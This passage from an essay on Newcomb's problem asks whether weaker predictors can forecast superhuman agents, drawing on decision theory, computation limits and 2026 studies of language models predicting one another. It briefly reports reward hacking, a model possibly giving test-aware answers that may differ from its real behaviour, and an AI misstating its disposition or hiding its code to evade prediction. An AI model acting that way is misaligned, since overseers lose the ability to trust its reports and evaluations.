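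A predictor that had only just passed the threshold would need a very long track record to confirm it. If half of all targets one-box, a predictor with 50.05% accuracy would need about four million forecasts for its lead over coin tossing to be twice the typical chance variation. At 60% accuracy, 100 forecasts would be enough. But the target doesn't need proof, because EDT works with the target's own probabilities. Suppose the target thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor is right 60% of the time about each choice, and a 99% chance that it has no skill at all. If the target's own choice doesn't change those odds, it should expect a dependence of 1% of 0.2, or 0.002, which is above the threshold, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

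This makes the objection about superhuman agents hard to sustain under EDT, at least when the large prize is 1,000 times the small one. For the objection to work, the target would have to be nearly certain that the predictor has no skill at all. That doesn't follow from Vinge's principle or Yampolskiy's proof, or from showing that a weaker predictor will often be wrong. The objection is stronger when the prizes are closer in value. With $900,000 in the transparent box, a predictor that is right 90% of the time about each choice isn't accurate enough to matter.

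### Why overall accuracy misleads

A less accurate predictor can give an EDT agent a reason to one-box when a more accurate one does not. If 95 of every 100 targets two-box, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is 95% accurate but leaves every opaque box empty. One-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000, so the dependence is zero and even EDT recommends two-boxing. A predictor that is right only 60% of the time about each choice fills the box for 60% of one-boxers and 40% of two-boxers, a dependence of 0.2. One-boxers then average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

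In this population, a predictor with 95% overall accuracy could have a dependence from zero to about 0.95. If targets were evenly divided between the two choices, the same accuracy would imply a dependence of 0.9.

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) overlooks this difference. Gardner's readers favoured one-boxing by five to two, so the article points out that anyone could predict them with over 70% accuracy by always saying "one box". It offers this as evidence that the paradox doesn't require a very accurate predictor. But such a predictor would put a million dollars in every opaque box, and two-boxers would always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. EDT and CDT would both recommend two-boxing, so there would be no paradox.

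Weather forecasters have known since 1884 that high accuracy can be misleading when an event is rare. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) describes the tornado forecasts of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. He was right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (over 96%). A critic soon pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado.

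Finley did have skill, though. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, and gave a false alarm on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one. He therefore forecast a tornado about 55% of the time when one followed and 2.6% of the time when none did. The difference, 0.52, is called the Peirce skill score, and Ebert and Milne argue that it is the only measure in the literature that suits forecasts of rare, severe events. This score is the same quantity as dependence in Newcomb's problem. If a Newcomb predictor had Finley's record, with one-boxing in place of tornadoes, one-boxers would average about $549,000 and two-boxers about $27,000, even though 72% of the predictor's one-boxing forecasts would be wrong.

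"Right 90% of the time" is also ambiguous. It usually means the predictor correctly forecasts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing another natural reading, which doesn't imply the first: 90% of the people predicted to one-box do so, and likewise for two-boxing.

Suppose a predictor considers 100,000 people and predicts that only ten of them will one-box. Nine of those ten do one-box. Of the 99,990 people it expects to two-box, 9,999 one-box instead. Each kind of prediction is right 90% of the time, but only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers get the million. One-boxers average $899 and two-boxers average $1,011, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

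Whether a superhuman agent faces a Newcomb problem depends on how the predictor's forecasts differ between agents that one-box and agents that two-box. If nearly all superhuman agents choose the same way, a predictor could predict almost all of them correctly without being able to tell which ones will choose differently.

### A simulation with an adjustable predictor

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) varied a predictor's accuracy to see where the best policy changes. Their agent is infra-Bayesian, which means it doesn't have to assign a probability to every hypothesis. If it has no good basis for choosing probabilities, it can judge each policy by the worst result that any hypothesis allows.

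The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor knew p and forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α was its accuracy, from 0.5 to 1. It guessed at random when α was 0.5, and forecast one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxed when α was 1.

The agent's average payoff in this setup is 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11). The agent does best by never one-boxing if α is below 0.55, because the last term is then negative, and by always one-boxing if α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns an average of $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy on both sides of this point.

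The result matches the 55% threshold for stakes of ten to one. It doesn't show that an agent could learn the threshold from experience, because the programmers gave the agent both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Bell and colleagues' learning programs, which had to estimate the payoffs, tended towards two-boxing.

An infra-Bayesian agent could reach a different answer if it were unsure of the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it knows only that α is between 0.5 and 0.9. By the formula above, always one-boxing could earn as little as $5 on average, and always two-boxing as little as $2. One-boxing half the time earns an average of $5.50 at any accuracy, so an agent guarding against the worst case would choose by tossing a fair coin. An EDT agent would average over the possible accuracies and one-box if it expected α to be above 0.55. How a superhuman agent should respond to doubts about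 its predictor therefore depends partly on how it handles uncertainty.

### Why CDT sets no threshold

Lewis accepted the calculation of 0.5005 but rejected the advice based on it. He thought it rational to take the $1,000 "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". For him, the threshold was only the point where the theories begin to disagree, since below it both recommend two-boxing.

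In his comments in Gardner's column, Nozick gives an example meant to show that dependence alone is no reason to act. A man knows that one of two men was his father. Only one of them carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a tendency towards scholarship. The man would prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing it would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick considers it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, since the choice can't change who his father was. He admits that a clear case can't settle a harder one by itself, and that anyone who relies on such a comparison must also explain why the harder case seems less clear.

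If Lewis is right, a target should take both boxes once they are filled, however good the predictor is, so the objection about superhuman agents doesn't change what the target should do. But being harder to predict raises the average winnings of agents that two-box and lowers those of agents that one-box. If the predictor's accuracy for each choice falls from 99% to 60%, two-boxers' average rises from $11,000 to $401,000, while one-boxers' falls from $990,000 to $600,000.

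Accuracy also matters to a CDT agent that can cultivate a tendency to one-box before the prediction. Cultivating one is worthwhile if the resulting dependence exceeds 0.001, the same threshold that EDT applies to the choice itself.

A CDT agent may also suspect that its choice affects what is in the box. Schmidtz and Wright imagine that the predictor also works as a stage magician and that someone is thumping around beneath the stage where the box sits. They think a player who can't rule out influence has reason to one-box. If there is a probability c that the choice determines whether the box is full, one-boxing gains an average of $1,000,000c − $1,000 over two-boxing at the usual stakes, so CDT recommends it when c is above just 0.1%. A target might suspect a trick if the predictor had an astonishing record, but probably wouldn't if it were 60% accurate.

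Neal gives another reason why accuracy could affect CDT's advice. He argues that only a predictor that simulates the target's thoughts could be almost perfectly accurate. The target would then have to consider that it might be the simulation, in which case its choice would determine what goes into the box. Neal concludes that CDT recommends one-boxing against such a predictor and two-boxing against the less accurate predictors that could exist today.

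### Nozick's demand for near-certainty

Nozick thought the puzzle needed a predictor far more accurate than EDT's threshold. Neal quotes him as saying, "It is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct." Nozick presumed that if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, everyone would take both boxes.

The objection about superhuman agents would be much stronger if he were right. A weaker predictor might forecast a superhuman agent with 60% or even 90% accuracy without creating a real puzzle, so the objector would only have to show that the predictor can't be almost certain, not that it has no skill. That would be easier to show for a target whose choice depends on reasoning the predictor can't follow, but the predictor could still be almost certain about a target with a known habit of one-boxing.

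Neal thinks Nozick was wrong to claim that everyone would two-box if the predictor were 60% accurate, and the letters to Gardner's column support Neal. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Nozick reported that many of the one-boxers saw "no problem at all", calculated the threshold and said they would one-box at any accuracy of at least 0.5005. People who write to a mathematics column may not be typical, and they weren't playing for real money, but their answers are hard to reconcile with Nozick's claim. Philosophers also commonly discuss the problem with a predictor that is 90% or 95% reliable.

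Neal does see one advantage in very high accuracy. Targets find it harder to believe that they are exceptions. If a predictor is wrong about one target in ten, a target may suspect that something it knows about itself puts it in that tenth.

Schmidtz and Wright report that Nozick, though a two-boxer, found the case for one-boxing compelling if the predictor was known never to be wrong. They reply with the example of a predictor that has no million dollars, so it always leaves the opaque box empty. Someone explains this to each player, and every player sensibly takes both boxes. The predictor is never wrong, but nobody has a reason to one-box, so even a perfect record doesn't guarantee that what is in the box depends on the player's choice.

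Nozick later concluded that nobody should have complete confidence in either argument. As Slate explains his view, even committed two-boxers would take one box if the transparent box held only $1, and nearly all one-boxers would take both if it held $900,000. The $1 case is stronger evidence for his conclusion, because CDT recommends taking the extra dollar however accurate the predictor is. In the $900,000 case, an EDT agent could switch without losing any confidence in its theory. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, EDT recommends two-boxing once the transparent box holds more than $800,000.

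A simple way to give both arguments some weight is to take a weighted average of the advantage of one-boxing under each theory. If EDT has weight w and CDT has the rest, the average favours one-boxing when w times the dependence is greater than the ratio of the prizes. At the usual stakes, equal weights raise the required accuracy only from 50.05% to 50.1%. Even someone who gave EDT a weight of 1% would one-box against a predictor that was right more than 55% of the time about each choice.

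## Predictors with more time, computing power, data or earlier access

A predictor less intelligent than its target can still reach the modest accuracy EDT requires if it has other advantages. It might have three days to work on a choice the target must make in ten minutes. It might have a copy of the target's code, or records of what the target did years ago. The target can weaken each of these advantages if it knows about them and has the means.

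### What it costs to predict a calculation

A predictor that learns a program's choice by running a copy needs enough computing time to run it. The time hierarchy theorem, a result in the theory of computation, gives a rough idea of how much.

Suppose a program receives an input n symbols long and answers yes or no within n² steps. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that a single program can simulate any such program in n^2.0001 steps. For a million symbols, that is only 0.14% more than n², though the bound holds only for large enough inputs and practical simulators usually take more steps. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no method can predict all such programs in far fewer than n² steps.

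The proof also uses diagonalization. If a forecaster needed only n^1.5 steps, a program could run it, do the opposite of what it predicted and still finish within n² steps for large n. The forecaster would then be wrong about a program it was supposed to predict.

Predicting an agent might take as much computation as the agent itself uses, which some people find reassuring. Aaronson replies that one agent, Alice, could still predict another, Bob, because she needs only "a bit more computational power than Bob has". Like Rice's theorem, the time hierarchy theorem limits only methods that work for every program. For example, if a program multiplies enormous numbers for an hour, ignores the results and takes one box, anyone can predict its choice in seconds by reading its last line.

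A human predictor may well have less computing power than a superhuman Bob. But to simulate Bob's choice, the predictor only has to match the computation Bob puts into that choice, and the predictor may have much more time to do so.

### Ten minutes against three days

Suppose the target has ten minutes to choose between one box and two, and runs on a computer that performs 1,000 trillion steps a second. The predictor performs 10 trillion steps a second and knows nothing about decision theory. It can only run a copy of the target's program, using two of its own steps for each of the target's.

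Each minute of the target's thinking therefore takes the predictor 200 minutes. It needs 2,000 minutes, or just over 33 hours, to cover all ten minutes. If it has three days before it must fill the boxes, it finishes in time and its forecast is right.

If the target instead has 30 minutes and nothing else changes, the predictor needs 100 hours but has only 72, so it has to fill the boxes without knowing how the target's thinking ends. The longest deadline for the target that the predictor could have handled is 21.6 minutes.

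An unfinished simulation may still be useful. After 72 hours, the predictor can see which way the copy was leaning at 21.6 minutes. If this leaning matches the final choice for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, the dependence is 0.6, which is 600 times what EDT requires at the usual stakes.

A target without a deadline, like the one in Neal's version of the problem, can overcome the predictor's advantage by thinking for longer, but only if the extra thinking might change its choice. If the target sticks with the choice it made in the first minute, another hour of thought won't make it harder to predict.

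With ten minutes, the target also can't escape prediction by repeating the predictor's work, because that would take at least twice as many steps as the target has. A target with much more computing power might escape this way, like the avoider in Lewis and Richardson's race.

### Getting the information

A simulation needs an accurate copy of the target. Aaronson sets the computational obstacles aside and asks whether a predictor could physically gather enough information about its target. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether people's choices depend on such fine details of the brain.

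A program on an ordinary digital computer doesn't have this protection. Neal points out that a predictor could copy an AI's state exactly, run the copy on a faster computer in the same artificial environment, and predict the AI's choice perfectly. If the predictor controlled the AI's computer, it wouldn't need a faster one, because it could pause the AI until the copy had finished. A superhuman AI might therefore be easier to predict than an ordinary person, at least for someone with access to its computer.

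The target could prevent the predictor from duplicating it by keeping its code and memory secret. It could also base its choice on something the duplicate can't see, such as live video from outside or a newspaper published after the forecast. Both defences are easier for a target that controls its own hardware.

### Repeated trials and forgotten records

A predictor that can't copy the target might be able to learn from its past choices. Aaronson once wrote a program, much like the one in the coin-matching game, that predicted whether people would press G or H next. It was regularly right about 70% of the time. He compares this with an experiment by Soon and colleagues, who used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press at least four seconds later, and were right about 60% of the time. The tasks differed, since Soon and colleagues left long gaps between trials to stop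 earlier presses from influencing later ones. Still, a short history of choices was at least as useful for prediction as expensive brain scans.

In a series of Newcomb problems, a target can use its earlier choices to influence later predictions. Suppose the predictor fills the box in the first of ten rounds, then predicts in each later round that the target will repeat its previous choice. The target can one-box nine times and take both boxes in the tenth, for a total of $10,001,000. Even CDT recommends one-boxing in the early rounds, because doing so causes the predictor to fill later boxes. Neal rules out such motives, which he thinks probably means letting each person play only once.

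The predictor could respond by hiding which round is last. If the target is digital, the predictor could restore it to the same saved state before each trial, so it wouldn't remember the earlier ones. The target could still make its record less useful to the predictor by deciding with a coin toss, but in Newcomb's problem this may cost it much of the million.

Targets can't allow for records they have forgotten. A woman might answer a survey about Newcomb's problem as a student and later forget it. Twenty years on, the predictor finds her answer and assumes she still holds the same view. If that assumption is correct for 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers, the dependence is 0.4. She can still think the problem through again, though, and might change her mind.

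Language models usually don't remember their past conversations, so researchers can test how much records of those conversations help a predictor. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often, under different conditions, models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates, scoring the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

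| What the forecast relied on | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own forecast, after reading its measured record | 0.19 |
| An outside model's forecast, after reading the same record | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of the record than the models it described, with an advantage of about 0.1 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). The most successful method used no information about the target, but it depended on the models behaving alike. Its correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and about zero on a test of whether they follow policies.

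Records can also go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. A predictor relying on the same records would have the same problem.

### An early look at the target

A predictor may have examined its target when the target was less capable. Suppose a programmer copies an AI system on Monday, when it is slow and has no information about Newcomb's problem. By Friday, the system is a thousand times faster and has read the whole literature. Monday's version takes little computing power to run and had no reason to hide anything, but the programmer has to predict what Friday's version will do.

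Predicting the system's Friday choice from the Monday copy may be easy if the choice follows from a short rule that the system can't edit, because the upgrade leaves the rule in place. It will be harder if the choice depends on an argument that the system first reads on Thursday. The programmer could give the Monday copy the same upgrade and let it read the same argument, but would then have to simulate Friday's version in full.

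A new ability can change a system's behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one question about its behaviour when reasoning was turned off, but answered it when reasoning was turned on. Someone who had seen only the version without reasoning would have made the wrong forecast about the version with it.

Early access to the target is also less useful if the target later changes its decision rule, as a CDT agent might before facing Newcomb's problem. This partly supports the objection about superhuman agents, because a more capable target is more likely to find reasons to revise its earlier views.

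### Does near-perfect prediction require simulation?

Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of a person and the room could predict the person's choice correctly 99.99% of the time, because the choice might depend on whether an old memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks. Statistics from other people can't capture such accidents, because no earlier person had the same brain in the same situation.

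His claim depends on how many people's choices are decided by accidents like these. Suppose 1% are, and the predictor can only guess at those choices. Even if it is right about everyone else, its accuracy can't exceed about 99.5%, so it would need something like a simulation to reach 99.99%. But if everyone has a firm habit, it could reach 99.99% by knowing those habits. A predictor might also read an AI's code and, without running it, prove that the AI will one-box.

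Neal also argues that the target can't tell whether it is the simulation. This assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious and have the same thoughts. The target should then assign a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. If it is real, one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. The average gain from one-boxing is $499,500, so CDT recommends it, however closely the simulation matches the real person's choices.

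This assumes that the simulation cares about the real person's winnings. If someone who might be the simulation cares only about themselves, and expects the predictor to switch the simulation off either way, their choice matters to them only if they are the real person, so CDT recommends two-boxing again. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who isn't sure whether they are the simulation or the real person.

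A predictor's extreme accuracy isn't enough for a target to conclude that it may be a simulation, since the predictor might be relying on a habit or a proof. But as with the stage magician, if the target assigns a probability of just over 0.1% to being a simulation and cares about the real person's winnings, one-boxing is the better choice under CDT.

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person perfectly. He suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious copy quite similar to the original, but that some people's copies would often choose differently from them. The person being predicted might also use outside information, which would make the copy less accurate, so the predictor would have to isolate the room.

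### Experiments with weaker models forecasting stronger ones

Few published experiments have a weaker model forecast a stronger one's choices. Researchers often have the stronger model forecast the weaker one's choices instead. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for example, a much more capable model investigates the target model. The paper calls this capability gap unrealistic, because only a model of roughly equal capability would be available to investigate a frontier model.

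The closest match is an experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They asked 18 target models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave a company. Five predictor models, none of them state of the art, then predicted how each target would answer a similar question with one or two details changed. The predictors received the target's original answer, either alone or with the target's explanation of it. The experiment used 7,000 pairs of questions.

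Without explanations, the predictors were right on average about 74.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers and 72.5% of GPT-5.2's. Explanations raised these figures to 81.4% and 82.1%. Averaged over the targets, the individual predictors scored as follows:

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% |
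| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% |

The more capable predictors did better, as the objection implies. But explanations narrowed the gap between the best and worst predictors from 14.4 percentage points to 7.3, so information about the target partly made up for the difference in ability.

These overall accuracies don't measure how strongly the forecasts depended on the answers. The predictors also expected too many changes. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B forecast a different answer in 39% of the cases where the target gave the same answer again. The targets had no reason to avoid being predicted, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 differ much less in ability than the person and the superhuman agent in the objection.

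An agent's explanations can mislead a predictor that relies on them, even unintentionally. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained its choice by saying that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the pedestrians' genders. About 8% of GPT-5.2's explanations and 6% of Claude Opus 4.5's led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Predictors got most of the benefit of an explanation even when it came from a model other than the target. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 models' explanations of their own answers removed 35.9% of the predictors' errors, while explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer removed 31.7%. The difference suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning.

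Blandfort and Pawar's outside analyst also had to forecast models newer and more capable than itself. Its average correlation was 0.33 for three frontier models, each tested with reasoning on and off, and 0.25 for the six smaller models. It did no worse on the stronger models, but the two averages may cover different tests because the researchers left out cases where a model's behaviour barely varied.

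A predictor may not need to be a language model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a statistical model fitted to some of a language model's answers predicted its other answers. It explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers of highly capable models, and much less for weaker ones. This suggests that more capable agents are not always harder to predict, at least when the predictor already has their answers to many related questions.

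*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger model could predict a weaker model's behaviour better than the weaker model could itself. The predictor's general ability mattered at least as much as being the same model as its target. Similarity may help too, since work discussed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them.

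Training on a particular target can matter more than general ability. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read one run of a target's reasoning and estimate how likely it was to give the same answer again. To create the training data, they ran the target ten times on each question. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the true rates. Estimates by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from the same reasoning had correlations of 0.224 and 0.267, although these models used over 10,000 times as much computation.

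The forecaster started as a copy of its target, so it was not a weaker model predicting a stronger one. But this very small model predicted the target better than two of the most capable models of the time did, because it had learned from the target's past runs.

That advantage can disappear when the questions change. Levy and colleagues trained another forecaster on factual claims and mathematical problems, then tested it on logic puzzles. Its correlation fell to 0.005, and rose to 0.438 only after further training on the puzzles. A predictor that had only seen a target make other kinds of decisions might have the same trouble when the target first faced Newcomb's problem.

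## Predicting one decision instead of all behaviour

A predictor doesn't need experience of many kinds of decision if one fact about its target settles the decision that matters. In Newcomb's problem, it only has to find out whether the agent one-boxes.

Suppose a superhuman AI proves a theorem and then talks a stranger through a divorce. A human predictor couldn't have written a page of the proof and would have been wrong about nearly every sentence of the conversation. The AI then faces Newcomb's problem. If it follows CDT, it takes both boxes. If it follows EDT and believes the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, it compares an expected $900,000 from taking one box with $101,000 from taking both, and takes one. The predictor can do this calculation as easily as the AI can.

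To forecast the choice this way, the predictor has to know:

- which decision theory the AI follows
- what the AI believes about the prizes and the predictor
- whether the AI will act on its theory when the time comes

If the predictor has an independent 90% chance of being right about each of three things, it will be right about all three 73% of the time. Even if any mistake led to a wrong forecast, a predictor that did equally well with one-boxers and two-boxers would have a dependence of 0.46. At the usual stakes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the dependence is above 0.001.

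A strong chess player surprises a weaker one by finding moves the weaker one overlooked. Newcomb's problem has no moves for the predictor to overlook, unless the AI finds a trick such as scanning the opaque box. The AI's intelligence could still affect its choice by leading it to change its mind about which decision theory is right. But it might not, just as a very complex sequence may settle into a pattern that one of Legg's simple predictors can learn.

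The predictor might find the theory in the AI's code or infer it from earlier choices. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* suggests training a separate predictor on an AI's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity. Asking the AI is easier but less reliable, since a two-boxer has good reason to call itself a one-boxer.

### Telling the targets' methods apart

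Neal observes that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, whichever is rational, so predicting them would be trivial. His version of Newcomb's problem excludes such a group by requiring that some participants make each choice. Real participants reason in different ways, some badly, and Neal expects much of a predictor's skill to lie in foreseeing which "decision method (rational or not)" each will use.

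The question is trivial for the predictor, even though philosophers have argued about it for 57 years, because the predictor doesn't have to settle the argument. Once it has seen one perfectly rational participant choose, it knows what the others will do in the same situation.

This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman agents are too clever to predict, but it doesn't show that they would face a Newcomb problem. A predictor that gave the same forecast every time could be right about all of these agents, even though its forecast wouldn't depend on the target.

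If superhuman agents don't all reason alike, the predictor has to identify each one's method, and their intelligence may be a poor guide to it. For example, Lewis favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while Ahmed defends evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only one. A predictor couldn't tell which view each man held from an intelligence test, but could from a page of either man's work.

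### When the details change the choice

Knowing that a target has one-boxed before may not be enough to predict its next choice if that choice depends on the prizes, the predictor's accuracy or the wording of the offer. An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, shows how this can happen. It asked seven language models for their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven one-boxed. Four were American (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* had found the same agreement among mid-2025 models, using a single question.

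The author then asked whether the answer would change if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Gemini still one-boxed but was much less confident. Qwen declined to give a personal answer the second time.

DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time, in which case one-boxing would earn about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010. With these prizes, one-boxing is better under EDT only if the accuracy is above 99.95%, so DeepSeek's two answers are consistent with applying the same rule to different numbers. Grok calculated nearly the same averages but still took one box.

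A predictor would have been wrong about DeepSeek if it had relied only on the fact that both models had one-boxed for a million dollars, and wrong about Grok if it had assumed that both would maximize their average winnings. The predictor needs to know how the target's choice varies with the details, which is harder to learn than whether the target is "a one-boxer". But the predictor knows most of those details in advance, because it fills the boxes.

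The test used only a few prompts, and ChatGPT's stated confidence varied between responses. The agreement on the standard problem is less likely to be an accident. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a study in which the philosopher David Freeborn gave language models a questionnaire written for professional philosophers. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn warns that their answers may be inconsistent and shift under pressure in conversation.

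### Thinking again after the prediction

A predictor that has correctly identified the target's rule will still fail if the target abandons the rule before choosing. Philosophers disagree about whether a change of mind should be described as abandoning a rule.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists can justify one-boxing. An ordinary decision model derives the best act from an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Spohn places this inside a larger model that also represents how those states cause the act. As Neal describes Spohn's view, the agent has already decided before the prediction, even if it has never considered the question, because thinking about it later only reveals a view it already held. The decision can then help cause the prediction, which gives causal decision theorists a reason to favour one-boxing.

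Spohn applies the same approach to the toxin puzzle, in which someone will receive a fortune if they intend tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and will keep the money whether or not they drink it. He argues that drinking the toxin can be rational too.

Neal thinks Spohn's view of the decision conflicts with common sense, because people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one. He also thinks the problem must leave the target time to reconsider. If the target did its thinking before the predictor filled the boxes, that thinking might influence the forecast, and EDT and CDT might no longer disagree. He rejects Peter Slezak's suggestion of a predictor that detects a choice in the brain 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, because that leaves no time to reconsider.

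Suppose a woman walks in sure that she will take both boxes, thinks for three hours and takes one. Spohn could say that she was always someone whom that line of thought would convince. This may be true, but her "latent view" then includes everything that steered her thinking, such as a half-remembered lecture and the order in which the arguments occurred to her, and a predictor might have to simulate her to discover it. On Neal's description, she simply changed her mind, and a predictor that knew only her opinion when she walked in would have predicted wrongly. On either description, her choice may be predictable in principle but still hard to predict.

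Early opinions would remain useful to the predictor unless a great many people changed their minds. Suppose 500 people lean towards each choice when the predictor examines them, and a quarter of each group later switches. By going by their first opinions, the predictor correctly predicts 75% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers, a dependence of 0.5. To bring the dependence below 0.001, almost exactly half of each group would have to switch. These figures describe the whole group, and someone who remembers which way she first leaned has more information.

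After the prediction, a superhuman target might think of an argument that no human has considered. A weaker predictor can't foresee the argument, but it can estimate the chance that such an argument will reverse the choice. If that chance is 10% for every target, the predictor is otherwise right, and the two choices are equally common, the dependence is still 0.8.

A more capable target may also be less likely to change its mind after the prediction. If it has already worked through every known argument, and many that others have not found, it has fewer left to discover than a student who has just heard of the problem. How much this helps the predictor depends on what the target had already considered when the predictor examined it, and on how long the target then has to choose.

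### How stable language models' dispositions are

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that allows more systematic tests of language models. Some questions test whether a model understands the theories by asking what EDT or CDT would recommend. Others ask which option the model itself prefers when the theories disagree. Earlier work with these questions found that models that understood the theories better were more likely to favour EDT.

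Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Agreement with EDT also rose when the models used more computation. Further thought can therefore change a model's answer, as Neal would expect, but a predictor may be able to learn how the answer usually changes. The trend might not hold for other companies' models or for future training methods. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning could push models towards CDT, because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that cause high reward.

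Anthropic also examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend.

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | Times it chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT and not with EDT | 12 | 10 |

Someone who assumed that Mythos 5 would follow FDT, as Mythos 5 understood it, would have been right 100 times out of 102, compared with at most 92 times for someone who assumed that it would follow EDT. A real predictor would find this harder, because it would also have to work out what the model would take FDT to recommend.

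In one transcript, a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million. It sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or if there is a scandal costing $150 million and the recipient won't pay. Under EDT, the recipient should pay, since paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Under FDT, the recipient should refuse, because an agent that always refuses receives the letter only when there is a scandal anyway. Mythos 5 refused, but it had recognised the problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing, and noted that this was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected the result. A model that gives examiners the answer they expect could refuse in this test, as a model that follows FDT would, but act differently from it when real money is at stake.

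A predictor that knows which decision theory a model prefers can still get some of the model's answers wrong. Under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card, people who work on the question set listed 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. They judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of these, so switching from one theory to the other would not have corrected a predictor's errors on those 13.

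One of the 13 was a disguised version of the smoking lesion, a problem in which a genetic condition causes both smoking and cancer. CDT and FDT permit smoking, and many defenders of EDT say it does too, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* gave models the problem under its usual name, and all that answered, including the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, chose to smoke. The disguise may not explain the difference, since the models also differ, but a predictor that had tested only the famous version should be less confident about an unfamiliar one.

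The list of exceptions leaves out another 16 questions because their answers may reflect something other than decision theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT. Opus 4.7 said no in all four runs, which counts as the CDT answer but could just as well reflect a view about an assistant's duties. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 also says it doesn't endorse EDT, so a predictor that relied on its stated theory could mispredict its choices.

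Small changes in wording affect some models more than others. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis considered a form of Newcomb's problem. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each version of the question.

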